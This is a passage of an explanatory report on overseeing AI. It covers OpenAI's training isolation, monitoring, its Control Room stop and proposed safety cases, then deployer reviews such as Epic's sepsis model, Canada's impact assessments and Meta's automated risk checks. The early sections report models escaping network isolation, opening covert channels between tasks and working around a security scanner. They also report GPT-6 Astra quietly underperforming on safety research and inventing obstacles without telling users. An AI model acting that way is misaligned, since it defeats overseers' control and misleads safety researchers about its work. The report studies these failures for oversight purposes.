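OpenAI strengthened its isolation and monitoring in August, then went further after the September incident. It now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection. SecurityWeek reports that the company also redesigned its network so that one compromised job cannot, by itself, reach the internet or internal systems. OpenAI continually has its strongest models try to get through these barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the models have sometimes succeeded, for example by finding new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. These results suggest that OpenAI can't treat its isolation as complete.

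Monitoring used to concentrate on the largest training runs and on riskier uses by staff, but it now covers everything the most advanced models do in research. One system inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its written reasoning. Constantin says this takes about 20% more computing. Fortune points out that written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of why a model did something. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

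OpenAI says in *Control Room* that its central stop, also called Control Room, can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if Control Room itself fails. It acts on the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop into a particular experiment. The 35 seconds do not include the time staff take to decide, so Control Room would have saved little time in September if they spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do. If they were struggling to shut the run down, it would have saved hours. OpenAI has also set its systems to stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet, but the September run was also supposed to stop automatically.

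### Changing the environment or the model

All three measures change the environment, so a model that tends to work around restrictions will still have that tendency in a sealed network, just with fewer chances to act on it. OpenAI accepts this limit and holds that nobody can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Research models may not have finished their safety training. Experiments can also be much larger than anything a customer would run, and no person checks each action. In one experiment, 10,000 agents worked on a single mathematics problem.

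Isolation may still affect what a model learns. If an agent in training solves a task by getting around a restriction, reinforcement learning can reward the workaround, and the agent may use it more often. Blocking the workaround removes that reward. But a model trained entirely offline gets less practice behaving well on the real internet, which it will be able to use once staff or customers have it.

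OpenAI has sometimes changed the training. IT Brief New Zealand describes a model that openly worked around a security scanner. OpenAI responded by monitoring whole sessions instead of single actions. It also adjusted the model's training, because it had found that the model remembered instructions less reliably in long sessions. The training could make another attempt less likely, and the monitoring could stop one if it happened.

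### Worse work on safety research

A problem with GPT-6 Astra shows why the difference matters. When staff used the model for some safety research, they noticed it abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. OpenAI investigated and published the results in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as making models more capable, and about 10% when it described the work as safety research. The model did not tell users it was doing worse.

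The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some safety research involves tasks that look unpleasant, such as teaching another model to evade monitors so that researchers can improve the monitors. OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of these tasks. A researcher who gets a refusal can ask someone else or explain the purpose, but one who gets poor work may conclude that a promising safety method has failed.

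OpenAI's monitors mostly missed cases where the model quietly gave up on a coding problem. Help Net Security lists unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to bypass safeguards among the things the monitors check for, and giving up is none of these. A sealed training environment wouldn't have prevented it either, because the model could do it without escaping.

The gap grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. A review at the end of pretraining would have been too early to catch the full effect. Past experience would not have helped much, since the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The best time to check was during reinforcement learning, when OpenAI could have given several snapshots the same tasks under both descriptions and changed the training before the gap grew further. OpenAI published the finding about two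 months after Astra's launch.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed a required safety review partway through training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The first guidelines cover technical safeguards and how staff operate the training and investigate incidents of misalignment.

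For most models, this would move the main review from release to training. Developers would also have to produce evidence before continuing a run, instead of reviewers having to find a reason to stop it. Weak evidence would count against continuing, unlike on the night before the Challenger launch, when it counted against the Thiokol engineers who opposed launching.

OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Engineers can test part of a safety case by attacking an isolated network and timing a shutdown. It is much harder to show how a model will behave after another month of training changes its abilities. A safety case written in the first week could go out of date, as Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX did, unless the developer revises it as the model changes.

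In November OpenAI published a fuller account of its practices, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. 日本時事新聞 summarises the arrangement:

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor, including replays of past coding sessions |
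| Staff use | Real work, with access to the internet, company messages, source code and internal systems | The model's alignment, filters and monitoring | Further safety tests, a look back at alerts from staff use, and outside testing of the most capable models |
| Release | Products for the public and other organisations | The model's alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse | None, but OpenAI keeps looking for misuse and misalignment |

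The move to staff use is the most important of these points for a model like the one behind the July break-in, which OpenAI never intended to release. Isolation also largely stops providing protection at that point, so a fault it had contained could start to do damage.

The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. Reviewers can now object at more points than they could when review centred on release. But under the 2025 framework the chief executive still makes the final decision, and the outside assessors that OpenAI admitted in November have no veto. OpenAI has not yet had to show what happens when its reviewers reject a safety case and its leaders want the training run to continue.

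### When the law requires a review

American law concentrates on published rules, reports and incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers must also publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

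New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the news site The Paypers, says the law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither state requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before training a model, so neither has an equivalent of gateway two for tall buildings in England.

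The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet those duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the code and with SB 53. OpenAI assesses a model before deploying it, and does not deploy it if the remaining risk is too high. It may run lighter tests at other times, for example when it has reason to think a model's risks have changed. In Europe, it must update its report on a model if further training materially changes what the model can do. The FAA lacked a similar rule in 2016, when Boeing changed MCAS.

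These commitments cover smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. But they apply mainly to models OpenAI has released. They cover internal models only "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around human oversight.

The July break-in raised the question of whether the AI Act applies to testing. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), from The Next Web, notes that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the law. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A model that breaks into another company's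 computers is acting in the real world, but its developer had planned an isolated test, so a court could plausibly rule either way.

If the lawyers are right, a model that never goes on the market could cause harm during a test without its developer breaking the Act. The Commission may soon have to decide whether they are. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and to fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

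### Pausing alone or together

The usual objection to a voluntary pause is that rivals keep training, customers move to the better model, and the company that paused loses influence over how others build AI. If the rivals are also less careful, the world may end up no safer. Sam Altman seems to take this objection seriously. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a pause with rival companies, and that agreement might be difficult to reach.

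The Preparedness Framework makes some allowance for the same worry. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are reasonable, but they still allow a release by the least careful developer to lower the standard for a more careful one.

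The pauses themselves seem to have cost OpenAI fairly little. Together they lasted less than four weeks, and the company launched a major model between them. It could also choose what to stop, and in August it kept smaller experiments going while holding back the largest run. A longer pause would be more expensive, and the extra monitoring is a continuing cost. But the comparison should include the harm another break-in would do to OpenAI through investigations, lost customers and new restrictions.

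OpenAI's rivals may need the same repairs. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed the first three of Claude's break-ins during security tests. A company that fixes its training systems first may fall behind for a month, then move ahead when its competitors have to pause.

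Dario Amodei outlined a more ambitious response in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers, and would let the government block risky training. A developer with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The law would apply to every American developer at once, so none would lose ground to the others by obeying it.

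David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. The criticism has some merit, because a large company can more easily leave a new model partly idle for three months than a small one can. But if the rule applied only to models much stronger than existing ones, few small companies would have to follow it. Foreign developers are a bigger problem, since an American law would not bind them without an international agreement. Someone would also have to decide when a model was "much stronger", and METR's estimates for Mythos Preview were already very imprecise.

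The proposed wait is 60 to 90 times as long as Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview, which missed the model's most worrying behaviour partly because it was so rare. If staff could use the new model for other work during the wait, under close monitoring, reviewers could search millions of real sessions before the model helped train its successor.

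## Organisations that deploy AI: impact assessments, ethics teams and bought-in models

Unlike a developer such as OpenAI, most organisations that use AI can't change how a model is trained when they find a fault, because they buy a finished product from another company. A hospital or government department that reviews such a product can refuse it, adjust its settings, limit what staff use it for, or choose a different product. It has the most choice before it signs a contract, and less once its staff depend on the product.

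### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage the organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that calculates every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

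Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the sepsis prediction model before researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it in June 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 27,697 patients and their 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, so its sensitivity (the share of cases it caught) was 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and sepsis occurred in only 12% of them.

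Even the correct alerts often gave doctors no new information. The researchers found that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, much better than the 0.63 the Michigan researchers got. This standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Tech Brew (2021) described the Michigan result less precisely, as the model being correct 63% of the time.

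The difference came mainly from how Epic had defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Singh thought this definition was of little use to a hospital, though he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

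A hospital could have discovered this before switching on any alerts by running the model in the background for some months and comparing its scores with what happened to the patients. It would have needed its own results because the model's accuracy varied between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a later study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

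Not every hospital dropped the model after the 2021 study. STAT reports that some turned off the alerts and that doctors at others learned to ignore them. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that only 7.6% of alerts were correct and the median warning time was zero at two county emergency departments still using the model in 2023.

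The University of Michigan's hospital used the original model for its alerts until it switched to a newer version in November 2024, more than three years after the university's researchers published their results. Hospitals are under pressure to screen for sepsis because medical guidelines strongly recommend it and government agencies judge hospitals partly on their sepsis care. A reviewer who wants to remove a poor tool may therefore have to suggest a replacement.

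### A version trained on each hospital's patients

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports Epic's statement that work began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The study therefore can't have prompted the project, though it may have influenced the result. The new version uses an international definition of sepsis. STAT (2022) reported a larger change, which was that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' records before using it. This gives deployers some of the control that developers normally have.

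The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at each that would catch 60% of cases:

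| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

With the old version, only 7% to 14% of flagged patients had sepsis. With the new one, staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. The best threshold also varies so much between sites that Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's.

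For the 60% figure, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of a visit and had no blood count, because the new version can't give a reliable score without a count during that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are included, the threshold in the table catches only about 42% of Michigan's cases.

All four health systems switched to the new version first and measured its performance afterwards. This can make a model look more accurate than it is, because a doctor who gets an alert may order the blood cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. The number of recorded sepsis cases did not rise after the switch, so the effect was probably small. Wong and colleagues say it would have been better to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

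Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States, did test the new version without showing doctors its scores. The group trained the model on about 250,000 past visits, then ran it silently for more than five months in 2024 (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It flagged a fifth of all visits, and only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Under two other common definitions of sepsis, that share was 6% or 7%.

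The group's managers therefore had good local evidence before deciding whether to use the model, and would have lost nothing by rejecting it. The trial could not show whether the alerts would save lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one study of an Epic sepsis alert in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%, but that study compared patients before and after the alert began and identified them from billing codes. Doctors paying more attention to sepsis may diagnose more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among diagnosed patients even if the alert saved no one.

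Many hospitals have not made the change. In May 2025, 125 healthcare organisations were using the old version and 78 were using the new one. By August, 95 were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one. The work of preparing local data and training the model may explain part of the delay.

### Canada's two assessments

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires federal departments to assess an automated system at the start of the design phase and again before it goes into use. The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, for example in immigration.

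Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that departments must complete, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps taken to reduce it. The risk questions carry up to 169 points. They ask how the system works, what data it uses, how seriously its decisions affect people, and whether anyone can reverse them. If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 points for reducing risk, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. The resulting percentage puts the system on one of four levels, and the level determines the department's duties. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in a 2023 version that the government has since amended, sets these among others:

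| Level | Score | Expert review | Decisions about people | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

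The deduction can move a system down a level. Suppose a system for checking benefit claims has 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it on level III. If the department has 61 points for reducing risk, it gets no deduction. With 62 points, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system.

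The rule for unknown answers also tends to lower the first assessment's score, because a department that doesn't know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option. At the start of design, the department may not have decided which data the system will use, and questions about data carry 55 of the 169 risk points. A risky system could therefore look fairly harmless while it is still easy to change. The second assessment should correct the score, but by then the department may have bought or built the system.

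The senior official who runs the programme that will use the system is also responsible for the assessment, so the people with the most to gain from automation fill in the form. Experts must finish their review before the system goes into use, but the directive doesn't give them a veto. The system needs approval from outside the department only at level IV.

The directive does deal well with later changes. Departments must review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change.

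### Few published assessments

Departments must publish the final assessment, but few have appeared. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early *Globe and Mail* report that departments had submitted only one, from the Treasury Board itself. According to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024), departments had published 22 by August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect. Nearly half of the published assessments concern systems at the immigration department.

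A low count doesn't prove that departments broke the rules, because the directive excludes systems still being tested and applies only to those that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. But without a full list of the systems it covers, nobody outside government can tell how many assessments are missing. Researchers writing in The Conversation called for a public register, which would reveal the gaps.

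The Canadian government's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the timing of the assessments' release among the challenges. In 2023 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that experts finish their reviews before a system goes into use, and the directive now requires this. In November 2024 the government also added a requirement for departments to approve an assessment before publishing it.

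The quality of assessments has also varied. In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, an official says that IT departments often ran the early assessments, and that technical staff may lack the background to judge legal questions or effects on people's rights. The immigration department's assessments reportedly improved when people from more disciplines took part. This account is plausible, but it comes from officials involved in the process and doesn't show that any system changed as a result.

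### Ethics staff who rely on persuasion

Many technology companies employ people to examine whether their AI products are fair, safe and respectful of privacy. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed practitioners at companies that develop or use AI about what helps or obstructs this work. They mapped the organisational structures that supported practitioners and those that practitioners wanted.

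*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) found that ethics workers had company policies behind them, but that these policies were only loosely connected to what product teams did. Companies put products first and judged them by performance figures. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they relied on personal influence to persuade colleagues. The researchers call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because each had to build support for a concern without much help from the organisation.

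This arrangement can work when the ethics worker is persuasive and the product manager is willing to listen. But the result depends on who is in the job, and the worker's influence ends when they leave the company. It also makes objecting risky. The researchers found that ethics staff often put themselves at high personal risk, and that the risk may be greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds. Someone who loses goodwill with each objection will probably object only in the worst cases.

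Interviews are good at revealing this kind of pressure, but they can't show how often it changes a launch. People with frustrating jobs may be more willing to talk to researchers, and a product manager might describe the same dispute differently. A company could provide better evidence by recording each concern its ethics staff raise, when they raise it, and what the product team does about it. Bank regulators have advised banks to look for a similar record.

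A formal rule would also make objecting less personal, because an employee could point to the rule rather than rely only on their own judgement. OpenAI's 2025 commitment to block launches over a model's behaviour, for example, at least gives worried employees something to cite.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

For years, reviewers at Meta checked new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before launch to see whether they could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading or toxic content. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal company documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*).

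According to a TipRanks digest of the report, a product team under the new system fills in a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision". The decision identifies risks and lists what the team must do before launch. The documents indicated that automation would extend to sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Meta said it wanted to streamline decisions, was automating only low-risk ones, and would still have people handle new or complex issues. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection checks* reports that products in the European Union would keep a separate review process, and that Meta believed language models were starting to outperform people in some areas of policy.

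Meta's two descriptions are compatible if most changes in sensitive areas are small. Moving a button in a teenager's privacy settings, for example, may not need a committee's review. Quick decisions could also make reviews happen earlier, since a team that gets an answer in seconds can check several versions of an idea before writing any code. With human reviewers, the team might ask only once, after finishing the feature.

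But TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* (2025) reports that a former Meta executive told NPR the change meant "creating higher risks", because Meta would launch more changes faster, with less human scrutiny. EPIC, a privacy group unrelated to Epic Systems, argues that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact, because assessing them takes expertise from several disciplines.

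The questionnaire may be a bigger weakness than the AI, because the product team supplies all the information the AI reviews. The team wants to launch, so it could play down what is new about a feature, as Boeing's staff did with MCAS. A human reviewer can ask to see the product or call an engineer who seems worried. An automated reviewer could do some of this if Meta gave it access to the code and to test accounts, and people checked a random sample of the decisions it classed as low-risk.

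An automated reviewer would also repeat the faults in the company's policies. EPIC points out that Meta changed its rules on how chatbots talk to minors only after news outlets reported that the chatbots were having sexual conversations with them. A system that applied the old rules perfectly could have approved those conversations. A person might have too, but would have been more likely to notice that the rules were wrong.

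### Reviewing a product before buying it

A deployer's reviewers have the most influence while the organisation is still choosing a product. Rejecting a product at that stage means buying another or waiting, and no staff have to change how they work. But the reviewers need a say in the purchase as well as a chance to comment on it.

Ontario's provincial government used evaluators when it chose suppliers of AI scribes, which write up notes of patients' appointments for doctors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the evaluators noticed errors in the notes from most of the suppliers that won approval. Some notes contained incorrect or invented information, and others were incomplete. Five of the 20 approved suppliers had also failed to submit security and privacy assessments that the bidding process required.

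The evaluation took place at the right time and found the faults, but the government approved the suppliers anyway. A rule rejecting any bid with a required assessment missing would have stopped five of them without anyone having to persuade the government. A minimum accuracy standard would have taken more thought, because even a good scribe makes some mistakes, and doctors would have had to decide how many errors they could reliably catch when checking the notes.

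Contracts can give reviewers rights they would struggle to get later. Canada's directive requires departments that license proprietary software to keep the right to access it, test it and have outsiders audit it. It also requires suppliers to deliver every released version. These rights apply when a department needs them for a specific audit, investigation or court case, so they are less useful for routine checks. A hospital could ask for more, including permission to publish its test results, notice before the supplier changes the model, and the right to end the contract if the model performs badly.

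A single hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a company as large as Epic, whose software more than half of American hospitals and health systems use. Hospitals that buy together would have more leverage, but they would also share the consequences of a poor choice, as Ontario's doctors may.

Deployers have to test a model on their own data wherever possible. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the supplier of a facial recognition system for government services had tested it on too few people, who were not representative of the province's population. The ministry had not dealt with these gaps, so some groups might face more rejections or delays when using services online. A silent trial like Mass General Brigham's is a better approach, and the deployer should repeat it after major updates. Repeating the trial is harder when the developer runs the model on its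 own servers and can change it overnight, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in April 2025.

Reviewers also need the right to switch a product off if its performance falls below a limit that managers have agreed in advance. A hospital might decide to stop its sepsis alerts if fewer than one in ten are correct over a month, and to keep them off until someone corrects the problem. It would need another way to screen patients in the meantime, such as regular checks by nurses, and staff would have to stay practised in using it. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study couldn't turn off their alerts even for a comparison, so they would have found it hard to act on a bad result.
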